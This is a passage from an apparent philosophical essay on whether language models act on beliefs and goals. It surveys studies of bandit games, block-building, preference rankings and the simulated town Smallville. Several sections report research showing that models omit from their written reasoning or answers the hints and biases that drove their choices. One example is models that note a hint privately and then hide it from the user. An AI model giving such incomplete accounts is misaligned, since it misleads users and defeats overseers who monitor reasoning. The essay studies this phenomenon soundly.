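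Researchers often treat these two questions as one and call it "faithfulness". In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that models justify answers without mentioning the bias in the prompt that led to them. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), biasing models towards wrong answers could significantly reduce their accuracy, and the models frequently wrote reasoning to support those answers.

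Later tests mostly use hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which a model first answers a multiple-choice question. Researchers then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor favours one of the other options, chosen at random. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

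In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models acknowledge the hints they rely on. The rate of acknowledgement was often below 20 per cent. According to *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models tend to use a hint without mentioning it when it is a bare answer, but are more likely to mention it when it is an equation, which they have to work through.

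Some newer models mention hints far more often in their private reasoning, but rarely or never in their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS acknowledged hints in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of the answers it gave the user. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged them in 97.8 per cent of its chains of thought and 5.3 per cent of its answers. The overall rates depend heavily on how faithfulness is measured. One automatic judge rated the models' reasoning faithful in 69.7 per cent of cases, while another method gave 82.6 per cent for the same material.

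Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects a model's answer when its chain of thought doesn't mention the hint. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they found a chain of thought that gave this wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first few sentences of that chain and had it finish the reasoning 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced which facts the model recalled and how often it reconsidered, with the word "Wait" appearing 30 per cent less often in hinted reasoning.

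In these cases, the written reasoning helps cause the answer but omits another cause. The omission is a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. It is much less informative about whether the model acts on beliefs and goals, because a person can act on beliefs and goals without knowing where the beliefs came from.

### People who misreport their reasons

People also give wrong accounts of why they did something. Psychologists call a sincere but made-up account confabulation. The *Survey* notes that human explanations may omit important causes or aim to convince others.

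A manager might reject an applicant because of her name and sincerely explain that she was overqualified. Macar and colleagues found something similar when a small model, Qwen3-8B, evaluated job applications that differed only in the name. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such cases, but the names changed which considerations came up in the reasoning. A remark that a candidate was overqualified made rejection much more likely.

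The comparison with confabulation holds best for easy questions, where the answer is settled before the explanation is written. It is weaker for hard questions, because people typically confabulate after they have acted, while a reasoning model's writing helps determine its answer. Reasoning on hard questions is closer to motivated reasoning, in which someone does think a matter through but, without realising it, gives too much weight to whatever favours one side.

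Confabulation also doesn't describe the models in *Lie to Me* that mention a hint in their reasoning but not in their answer. These models have the information they omit, because the hint's influence is written in the reasoning they read as they answer. A closer human comparison would be an adviser who writes "the client's boss wants this" in private notes but leaves it out of the report.

### What training by reward changes

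Base models can also write out steps, if the prompt is right, because their training text contains worked examples. Reinforcement learning changes why a particular step appears. Suppose a model writes four chains of thought about a bus journey on a day with roadworks. Two begin by looking for delays and reach the right answer, which earns a reward of 1. The other two skip that step, get the answer wrong and earn 0. In a common form of the method, the algorithm adjusts the weights for each chain according to:

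push = (reward of the chain − average reward) × direction that makes the chain more probable

The average is 0.5, so every token in the successful chains gets a push of +0.5 and every token in the others gets −0.5. The model becomes more likely to look for delays because doing so led to right answers, even if nobody wrote an example of it.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) credits this training with making models' answers depend on their written steps. On five of its six tasks, removing one step from the reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini changed the answer 74 to 88 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1's answers also depended on its steps, while those of most of the 16 models compared hardly did. But the use of rewards can't be the whole explanation, because most developers use them in some form and commercial models differ in many other ways.

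The small DeepSeek model in Jia and Mu's experiment was unusually good at recovering from planted errors. This model was "distilled", meaning that it learned by imitating text from a larger, reward-trained model. The two results together therefore don't show that reward training makes a model rely on its steps and check them. If imitation can pass on the habit of checking, researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model learned it from its own successes.

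That history matters because Dretske counts an output as an action only if the system learned it from its benefits. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that Dretske's criteria don't separate agents from other learning systems, since a network trained on labelled examples also learns to respond selectively. He instead draws the line between reinforcement learning, which is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs (what they are good for), and learning from examples, where systems "merely learn to produce better outputs in response to individual inputs".

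In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) questions this contrast. He argues that language models and game-playing agents learn in the same basic way and differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce the feedback. The formula above gives his argument some support. If the algorithm didn't subtract the average, it would simply train the model on its successful chains as though they were existing text. Butlin's contrast still applies to the source of that text, since the model produced it and it became training material only because of its results.

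### One question, one score

Many reasoning models have learned from episodes that each consist of one question, one chain of thought with an answer, and one score. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada treats reinforcement learning as the basis for agency in artificial systems, and he illustrates this with an episode of that kind, in which a model works step by step through a puzzle about how many sisters a boy has. The example is difficult for his view because, from the outside, the model is learning to produce better outputs in response to individual inputs, which is how Butlin describes systems that aren't agents.

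Within an episode, however, each sentence changes what the model reads next, and training reinforces early sentences for what they make possible later. A step such as "Convert it to decimal" is useful only as a means to the answer. The model has therefore learned to produce some outputs for their consequences, but those consequences are all further text of its own. Someone doing long division on paper is in a similar position, and we would still say that she writes down the remainder in order to use it. Neither of them has to deal with events they didn't produce, such as a bus failing to arrive.

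So the case for minimal agency is stronger for reasoning models than for base models, but weaker than for a rat that presses a lever and gets food. The case would be stronger for a model that has learned from long exchanges with tools or users than for either a base model or a reasoning model.

### A habit of deliberating

A system can have minimal agency even if it acts purely from habit. A reasoning model has had far more rewarded practice than any rat, so we might expect its habits to be very strong.

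But a person who lists pros and cons out of habit before every decision still makes decisions that depend on what is on the list. Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners can reasonably be said to act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search through possible futures. A reasoning model that writes down when the bus would arrive and what the taxi would cost, then chooses between them, is doing such a search in words. The argument applies only where the words help to determine the choice, and the evidence for that is strongest on hard questions. On easy questions, the model might still combine beliefs and goals in its hidden states, but the written search would not be evidence that it does.

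The outcome can lose its value here too. Suppose the woman's message mentions that she is going to visit her sister, and a forwarded note below it says that the sister went home this morning. Nobody has told the model that the goal has changed. If it compares the bus and the taxi as usual, it is behaving like a rat that keeps pressing for spoiled pellets. If it points out that there is no longer any reason to go, it has connected the new fact with the purpose of the trip. One such success would be weak evidence, since training text contains many cancelled visits. Stronger evidence would require success in many unfamiliar cases, and would have to show that the model returns to its original choice when it doesn't draw that inference. Experiments with simple games also show that a model can reason soundly and still make a choice that doesn't match its reasoning.

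### Learning with frozen weights

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before people use it, so success or failure in a conversation doesn't change them. The definition of agency in *Agentic Large Language Models* requires an agent to use feedback from the world to adapt how it acts, so frozen weights seem to count against a model being an agent.

Dretske's condition is easier to meet because it concerns how the behaviour came about. A trained rat given a drug that stopped it from learning anything more could still press the lever because pressing had once brought food. Freezing a model's weights doesn't erase that kind of history either.

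A frozen model can also learn in a limited sense. The textbook notes that models increasingly learn while in use, not only during training. If the woman replies that the 8.15 bus no longer runs, the correction enters the context window, and the model can plan around it for the rest of the conversation. It can also use the correction for a purpose she hasn't mentioned yet, such as planning her journey home, which a stored value for "recommend the bus" could not do. But the weights don't change. If she starts a new conversation the next morning and nothing has carried the correction over, the model may recommend the 8.15 again.

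## Knowing the better option and not taking it: bandits and block building

If a model acts on its beliefs, it should usually take the option it has worked out to be best. Researchers can check this in simple games, where they know the best option and can read the model's reasoning. In two sets of experiments from 2025, models often worked out the best option and then chose a different one.

### A choice between two buttons

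In a bandit task, a player presses one of several buttons each round and receives a payoff. Each button's payoffs vary randomly around its own average, which the player doesn't know. The player tries to collect as much as possible over a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose there are two buttons. Blue has given rewards of 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, an average of 0.55. Green has been tried only once and gave 0.3. The "greedy" choice is blue, which has the higher average so far. But one press is weak evidence about green, and a player who never presses it again will never find out whether it is the better button.

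A standard method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty. One simple version is:

value of a button = average payoff so far + √(1 / number of presses)

Blue's value is 0.55 + √(1/4) = 1.05 and green's is 0.3 + √(1/1) = 1.3, so the player should press green. If green now pays 0.1, its average falls to 0.2 and its value to about 0.91, and the player goes back to blue. If it pays 0.9 instead, its value is about 1.31 and the player presses it again. An unpressed button gets an infinite bonus, so the player tries every button once before repeating any.

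The right choice also depends on the goal. Given the same estimates, finding out more about green is worthwhile with forty rounds left, but a player who wants the most from a single last press should take blue.

### Correct reasoning, familiar button

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave this task to three of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. They listed the earlier presses and payoffs in the prompt and told the model to maximise its total. With ten buttons, 50 rounds and written reasoning, the smallest model tried only 40 per cent of the buttons on average, and the other two tried 65 per cent. Without written reasoning, all three tried about a quarter.

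To find out whether the largest model lacked the knowledge to do better, the researchers told it to write out the UCB method, calculate the value of each button and act on the result. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button to which it gave the highest value really had the highest value. By this standard, 87 per cent of its reasoning was correct. Yet it made the greedy choice 58 per cent of the time and the best choice only 21 per cent of the time. (The article's introduction gives 64 per cent for greedy choices after correct reasoning. The lower figure may be a share of all choices.)

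These figures make the failure look broader than it is. A choice counted as greedy only if it was the best of the buttons already tried but not the best overall. Under UCB, that can happen only while some button is untried. In those rounds, the model can also easily pass the test of correct reasoning, because it only has to remember that untried buttons have infinite value.

In the one full response that Schmied and colleagues print, the model miscalculates the values of blue and green but correctly gives the untried buttons an infinite value. It says it will explore them later, then writes "The button with the highest UCB value is green" and presses green. Here the model's choice matches its conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the values. If this response is typical, "knowing" overstates what the model has, because it has the right premises but fails to combine them. That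 is still a failure on the third of the four questions.

The smallest model had a cruder tendency to copy whichever button press appeared most often. When the researchers took records of earlier presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times, it chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, even when another had given a higher reward. The largest model did so 14 per cent of the time. This resembles a rat's habit, except that repetition in the text was enough to produce it, without any reward. Schmied and colleagues suspect that it comes from training on existing text.

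The largest model did much better when the researchers made it try every button once at the start, and its results came close to UCB's. Once it had information about every button, it used that information fairly well in its choices.

### What training on payoffs changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning, with the payoffs as rewards, and both collected more reward. The share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. When the record contained only a few repeats, it chose the most frequent button 35 per cent of the time, down from 70 per cent. An extra reward for each untried button increased its exploration further. In noughts and crosses, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Since the payoffs and the opponent's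 moves came from outside the model, this training also strengthens the case for minimal agency.

Schmied and colleagues say that the training also narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. But they measured that gap in the 27-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones, so the improvement may come from better habits of exploration. This is plausible because when they trained the smallest model to imitate a UCB player, it played about as well as UCB whether the training examples included the player's calculations or only its moves. A model evidently doesn't need to write down estimates to play this game well.

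### Separating skill from pursuit

A poor result can mean that a model lacks the skill for a task or that it doesn't use the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it like this:

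goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model used everything it could do, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose one model measures blocks well enough to average 17 centimetres, but averages only 16. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. Another model also averages 16 centimetres, but it measures badly and could not do better, so its score is 1.

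Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. In the tower task, a command returns a block's height with a typical error of 10 per cent, and a model can repeat it as often as it likes to get a better estimate. The researchers first asked each model only to find the height of one block, and recorded the error. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the whole task by a builder who makes errors of this size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

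Three other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model was given the blocks' heights and only had to say how to divide them. In another, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most clearly didn't use their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but even they seemed to fall a little short in the two tasks that involved measuring, though the uncertainty was too large to be sure. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take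 several measurements, but didn't, and built a worse pair of towers than it could have.

Models often do worse with more in the context window, but the length of the text doesn't fully explain this result. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the steps themselves. The records also showed that models nearly always understood that they had to measure first.

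The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that models may also have learned other goals in training, such as keeping answers short and finishing promptly, and may balance them much as people weigh an explicit goal against saving energy. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of these other goals. Researchers could test this by adding a command that takes ten measurements at once. If models used it, they had probably been stopping early to be brief.

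These models are now well behind the leading ones, and newer models may score higher. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models but couldn't evaluate them systematically, because they often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. A model that does this isn't acting on feedback from its environment, even if its plan is good.

A high score wouldn't show that a model acts on beliefs and goals either, because a rat that presses a lever out of habit also makes full use of its abilities as long as the pellets are good. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore alters a grid in ways that leave the task equally difficult, checks whether the agent's behaviour stays the same, and probes the agent's hidden states for information about the goal.

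### Changing what success is worth

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran something close to a devaluation experiment on seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another, and used its choices to rank the outcomes. The rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices that had not been used to build them, so each model's choices were consistent with one another.

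The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition described in the prompt, which promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the promise. Leaving out ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written with an added appeal to make a real effort were judged better 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could improve their entries and the judges could detect the improvement.

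This resembles the overtrained rat, which goes on pressing for pellets it no longer wants, except that an outcome from the bottom of the ranking may still be a good one, such as saving lives in a country the model ranks low. A conscientious translator would work as hard for a low-ranked cause of that kind as for a high-ranked one. A condition in which winning would fund something harmful is closer to the poisoned pellet. Entries written in that condition won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries written with no sponsor, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals.

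So the models' work did get worse when success would do harm, perhaps because they took the consequences into account. However, Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and a harmful phrase in the prompt may trigger a worse answer by itself. The main result is good evidence that a ranking of outcomes isn't a standing goal that drives whatever a model does, but it doesn't show that models can't use a goal when choosing between actions.

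### A devaluation test for a language agent

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tells the model in words what success will bring. How the model learns this may matter. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, distinguish changes caused by a description in the text from those caused by the results of a machine's own actions. They cite an experiment in which people learned to fear a face by receiving shocks, by watching someone else receive them or by being told about them. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it, but those who had only been told about the shocks did not react when it appeared too briefly to see consciously.

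*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes sending a model through a maze with no written feedback. Researchers would steer its hidden states after each move, positively when it reaches gold and negatively when it reaches mould. They would then stop steering and see whether the model still seeks gold. Afterwards they would reverse the signals and test it again. But if the model has to repeat the same moves to learn about the reversal, a habit could adjust too, so a devaluation test has to change the value of gold outside the maze.

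Here is one way to do that. An agent has two levers, one of which gives copper tokens and the other tin tokens, and it can spend both in a shop. After it has practised, the researchers take the levers away and let it discover at the shop that one kind of token no longer buys anything. They can also let it see, without pressing, that someone has swapped the tokens behind the levers. Then they bring the levers back but hide what comes out, so the agent can't learn from new presses. If it combines what it has found out, it should choose as follows:

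| | Only copper buys things | Only tin buys things |
|---|---|---|
| Left lever gives copper | Left | Right |
| Left lever gives tin | Right | Left |

The agent needs both facts to choose correctly. An agent that always prefers the left lever will be right in two of the four cases, and so will one that responds to the shop but not to the swap. The researchers should also vary the amount of practice, because the smallest Gemma model's copying suggests that a long run of presses might make some models keep choosing the old lever.

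Schulz and Scheuber warn that a language model can produce the response an experimenter expects by extrapolating from text about how people behave. This is a serious problem when a model fills in an anxiety questionnaire after reading about an ambush. It matters less here, as long as the story is unfamiliar. To predict what a sensible person would do in all four cases, the model has to keep track of the levers and the shop and combine that information, which is what the test is meant to detect.

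### Stable enough to count as dispositions?

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that models have stable dispositions to act. They consider two families of theories. On one, a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. On the other, it needs internal states that play the right causal roles. Both require behaviour steady enough to be worth explaining by beliefs and desires.

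Goldstein and Levinstein find some support for the idea that models have beliefs and desires in the way models play games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In a study they cite, GPT-4 settled for a smaller share as the responder if it had already played the proposer. But a small change in a prompt's wording can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which they consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea.

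They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one has the goal of winning at chess and another the goal of writing a poem. This may explain differences between conversations, but it doesn't explain why Gemma calculated one thing and did another within a single response. Or perhaps a model's varied behavior comes from a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and models don't always say what they believe. But the user in that experiment had asked the model to follow UCB, so pressing the wrong button is hard to explain as an attempt to please. A goal of pleasing the user explains a model's behavior only if researchers can use it to predict that behavior.

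Everitt and colleagues found that the eight models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that each has some stable trait. But making an effort across many tasks is more like diligence than like a goal, since a diligent person still needs a goal to work toward.

### People also know better

People often fail to act on what they know. A smoker may sincerely believe that cigarettes are killing her and still light another. Nobody concludes from this that she has no beliefs, so it would be unfair to conclude that about a model from a few bad choices.

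We credit the smoker with the belief because it explains other things she does. She buys nicotine patches, keeps her cigarettes away from her children and would put this one out if someone told her it was laced with cyanide. There is some similar evidence for Gemma, since it chose well once it had tried every button. The smoker also has a craving, which explains why she doesn't act on her belief. A craving has no obvious equivalent in a model that presses green just after giving the other buttons infinite value. The simpler explanation is a learned tendency to repeat whatever has been rewarded so far, which is closer to habit than to weakness of will.

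The comparison works better for the models that stopped measuring their blocks. They may have had a competing goal, to finish quickly, and they responded to encouragement as a person might. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, its towers fell far short of what it could have built.

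## Beliefs and plans stored as text: the simulated town of Smallville

When a bandit game ends, the model loses the record of its button presses and starts its next conversation with no memory of the game. An agent that acts on beliefs over several days needs somewhere to store them. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) stored them in lists of English sentences. They built a simulated town, Smallville, gave each of its 25 inhabitants such a list, and had a language model decide what each inhabitant did. Anyone can read in these lists what an inhabitant supposedly believes and wants, which has made the town a favourite example in philosophy.

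Park and colleagues write that the inhabitants cook, chat and go to work, but call this description shorthand. They compare the inhabitants to Disney characters and say the inhabitants' behaviours "do not imply genuine agency".

### How an inhabitant works

Smallville looks like a simple video game, with houses, a college, a café and a pharmacy. The researchers wrote one paragraph about each inhabitant. They wrote that John Lin runs the pharmacy, loves his family and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a nice man. The scaffold splits John's paragraph into separate statements and stores them in his memory. It then adds a dated sentence for each thing that happens near him, such as "The refrigerator is empty".

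OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo runs all 25 inhabitants. At each step, the scaffold prompts the model with a description of one inhabitant, some of that inhabitant's memories, and the time and place, to generate what the inhabitant does next. If the model outputs that Isabella Rodriguez is making espresso, the scaffold prompts it again for what happens to the coffee machine, then changes the machine's state in the game from "off" to "brewing coffee". The scaffold also adds a sentence about this to the memory of anyone nearby.

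An inhabitant's whole memory would not fit in the model's context window, so the scaffold has to choose. It gives each memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of hours of game time since the scaffold last retrieved the memory, so it takes nearly six days to halve. The model rates the importance of each new memory from 1 (such as brushing teeth) to 10 (such as a break-up). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation, by comparing lists of numbers that the model produces for each text. The scaffold rescales each score so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the three together.

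Suppose that at four o'clock on Valentine's Day the scaffold searches for memories relevant to what Klaus Mueller, a student, should do next. Klaus has three memories, which the scaffold last retrieved 20, 5 and 1 hours earlier. Each cell gives the original value and then the rescaled one.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria invited Klaus to a party at five | 0.905 → 0 | 9 → 1 | 0.8 → 1 | 2.00 |
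| Klaus is writing a research paper | 0.975 → 0.78 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.5 → 0.40 | 1.68 |
| A desk in the library is free | 0.995 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.3 → 0 | 1.00 |

If the prompt had room for only one memory, it would include the invitation. But if the model had rated the invitation 3 instead of 9, it would score 1.50 and the research paper 2.18, so the prompt would include the paper instead. Klaus would then probably spend the evening on his paper, although the invitation would still be in his memory.

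Observations alone often aren't enough for the model to choose well on a character's behalf. When a user asked which acquaintance Klaus would choose to spend an hour with, the model named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom Klaus saw often but only in passing. The scaffold therefore has the model reflect whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a day. The model reads the latest 100 memories, proposes three questions they could answer, and draws conclusions from the memories that the scaffold retrieves for each question. One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research. The scaffold stores these conclusions in his memory alongside the observations. When the model had both, it chose Maria, who also does research.

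The model also writes a plan for each day in five to eight parts, then divides it into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, the model had Klaus eat lunch at 12, 12.30 and again at 1. The scaffold also stores the plan in memory, and at each step it prompts the model to decide whether the inhabitant should stick to the plan or react to something new. For instance, when a user changed the state of Isabella's stove to "burning", she turned it off and made her breakfast again.

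### From one aim to a party

Park and colleagues gave Isabella, who works at Hobbs Cafe, the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party there from five to seven. They also gave her friend Maria a secret crush on Klaus. They wrote nothing else about the party. Over the next two days of game time, Isabella invited friends and customers when she met them, and on the afternoon of the 13th she decorated the cafe with Maria's help. Maria asked Klaus to come with her, and he accepted.

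At the end, the researchers asked all 25 inhabitants whether they knew about the party. Isabella and twelve others did, and the researchers found the conversation in which each of the twelve had heard about it. Five of the twelve came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they had other commitments (Rajiv, a painter, was busy with an upcoming show). The other four said they were interested but had not included the party in their plans for the day.

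The researchers measured what the memory contributed by interviewing the inhabitants with parts of it switched off. They asked, for example, what an inhabitant would be doing at ten the next morning, or what he would do if his breakfast were burning. A hundred people then ranked the answers by believability, and the researchers converted the rankings into scores using a method similar to chess ratings.

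| What the model could use to answer | Rating |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| None of the memory | 21.21 |
| A person answering in character instead | 22.95 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the last two rows. The people who answered in character were paid online workers, not actors or writers, so their rating doesn't measure the best a person could do.

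These results cover only the inhabitants' answers to interview questions, not their actions, because every inhabitant lived through the two days with its full memory and the researchers removed parts of it only for the interview. Being believable is also different from having beliefs, since a cartoon character can be believable without having any.

Two demonstrations are more useful for the four questions, although neither was a controlled experiment. In the burning stove example, changing a represented fact changed what Isabella did. In the other, a user spoke to John as his "inner voice" and told him that he was going to run against Sam for mayor. John decided to run and told his wife and son, so a new aim changed his behaviour as well. The inhabitants can also be wrong about the town, because each has its own map, which goes out of date when the inhabitant leaves an area. The scaffold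 corrects the map only when the inhabitant returns.

Smallville is now a historical example. The simulation took several days to run and cost thousands of dollars, and it used gpt-3.5-turbo because GPT-4 was still invitation-only. Context windows have since grown from a few thousand tokens to around a million in some models, so a model can often read a long stretch of an agent's record at once. Many agents now also write and revise their own notes, whereas Smallville's scaffold logged everything and selected memories by formula. But the model still reads stored text and acts on it, as it did in Smallville.

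### The case for beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that agents like Isabella have beliefs and desires. Their eventual conclusion is that such agents may have lives that can go well or badly, but this first step doesn't depend on the rest. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The agent's memory contains sentences about what it has observed and what it wants.
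2. The model forms plans from these sentences, and the plans determine what the agent does.
3. On most leading theories, states that work in this way are beliefs and desires.
4. So the agent has beliefs and desires.

Most of the work goes into the third premise, which they defend one theory at a time.

According to representationalism, believing something means having an inner representation with the right content and the right effects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, which has three conditions. Beliefs must be capable of being true or false, and desires of being satisfied or not; both must cause things; and the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. An English sentence in Isabella's memory easily meets the first condition, and it meets the second because it affects what she does. Some philosophers think that people reason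 in an inner "language of thought", and on this view Isabella's language of thought is English.

Dispositionalists care less about what is inside an agent. On Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Isabella's invitations and decorations fit this well, even though Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rather overstate her efforts by saying that she invited every resident of Smallville, when only twelve had heard of the party. Philosophers such as Eric Schwitzgebel would not find this sufficient for belief, because they count dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of believing something. On that view, an agent without experiences is at best a borderline believer.

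The third family of theories is interpretationism. Its best-known form comes from Daniel Dennett, and other writers on artificial agents use it as well.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess program does better by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing the current through its circuits. For Dennett, being a believer consists only in being predictable in this way, with the condition, meant to exclude thermometers, that treating the thing as a physical object or an artefact wouldn't explain its behaviour just as well.

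List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds on this idea. He holds that a system has free will if it acts on states such as beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions, meaning that those states make the difference to what it does. He expects many people to object that Dennett makes agency depend on the observer. List's test is whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an agent that chooses and controls its actions. We have such reasons for people, because little would be left of economics, history and the law without references to choices. List doesn't try to settle whether any current system meets this test, but he cites a 2025 paper in which Frank Martela argues that agents built on language models do.

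The intentional stance correctly predicts that Isabella will invite people if she wants a party and believes that people come when invited. It predicts her guests' behaviour less well. Nine of the twelve had no stated conflict, and the stance predicts that someone who knows about a party, is free and would like to go will turn up. Five of the nine came and four didn't. The record of which memories the scaffold retrieved and what went into the day's plan is more helpful for explaining those four absences. One party is a tiny sample, but its guests fell well short of being "voluminously predictable", the standard Dennett sets.

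Shea's *Representation and Agency* contrasts approaches like Dennett's, on which having representations means showing a pattern of behaviour, with realist ones, on which representations are real internal states that the system calculates with. Approaches like Dennett's need the representations to be fairly coherent, because incoherent ones would leave no pattern to find. Realist approaches don't, but Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent. Smallville's agents have few such mechanisms. They draw conclusions from their memories during reflection, but no step checks whether two memories contradict each other.

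### Odd behaviour, and what the model does inside

In *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, Bradley (2025) replies to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that language agents' behaviour and architecture both cast doubt on whether they have the relevant mental states.

Smallville's inhabitants did many odd things. Some walked into shops after closing time. Mei often greeted her husband, John, formally and ended their conversations by telling him it had been good talking to him. Tom said he wasn't sure there was a Valentine's Day party, but that if there was one, he needed to discuss the election with Isabella there. The scaffold had retrieved his plan for what to do at the party but not the conversation in which he heard about it.

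People forget things too, and Fodor's third condition requires only that everyday psychology be *largely* true of the agent. Mei's stiffness reflects how OpenAI trained the model to talk more than what she believes. Tom's answer is harder to excuse, because a person who remembers planning a conversation at a party would normally infer that someone had mentioned a party. A better model might draw that inference, so I take cases like this as evidence about a weak model from 2023 rather than about agents with stored memories in general.

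The doubt about architecture is more serious. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table of sensible exchanges. If such a table replaced the model in Smallville and gave the same answers, Isabella would still invite her guests and her memory would hold the same sentences, but few people would say that the table reasons from beliefs and desires. On this argument, readable sentences and sensible behaviour aren't enough for belief, because what goes on inside the model also matters.

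A defender can answer that language models are not lookup tables, and that the Othello experiments show a model computing with a representation of its world. That is a good answer about the Othello model. But Smallville provides no evidence that gpt-3.5-turbo does the same, because Park and colleagues treated it as a component that takes text and returns text.

### Whose notebook is it?

The stored sentences might be like a shopping list, which has no desires and has no effect until somebody reads it. On this view, any beliefs in Smallville belong to the model that interprets the text.

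Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. They argued that if the notebook contains a museum's address, Otto believes the museum is there even before he looks it up. If they are right, a sentence on paper can be a belief. But the belief would belong to Otto rather than the notebook, and it would depend on how he uses the notebook.

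The same is true of an agent's memory, because the role of a stored sentence depends on the scaffold and the model. Suppose a scaffold stored the opposite of every aim and reversed it before the model read it. Isabella's file would say that she doesn't want a party, but she would still hold one. Someone who knew how the scaffold worked could read the file correctly, so this isn't an objection to the agent having aims. But nobody can find out what an agent wants just by reading its files. They have to change the text and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

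A related complaint is that the designers gave each piece of text its role. Plans guide the inhabitants because Park and colleagues wrote the program that way, much as a thermostat's dial controls the boiler because an engineer designed it to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the inhabitants differ from puppets. A marionette can behave in complicated ways without having a mind, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. They suggest that nothing whose behavior is explained this way has beliefs or desires of its own, which also excludes characters in novels. The designers of Smallville never thought about whether Maria would invite Klaus, so her behavior isn't explained this way.

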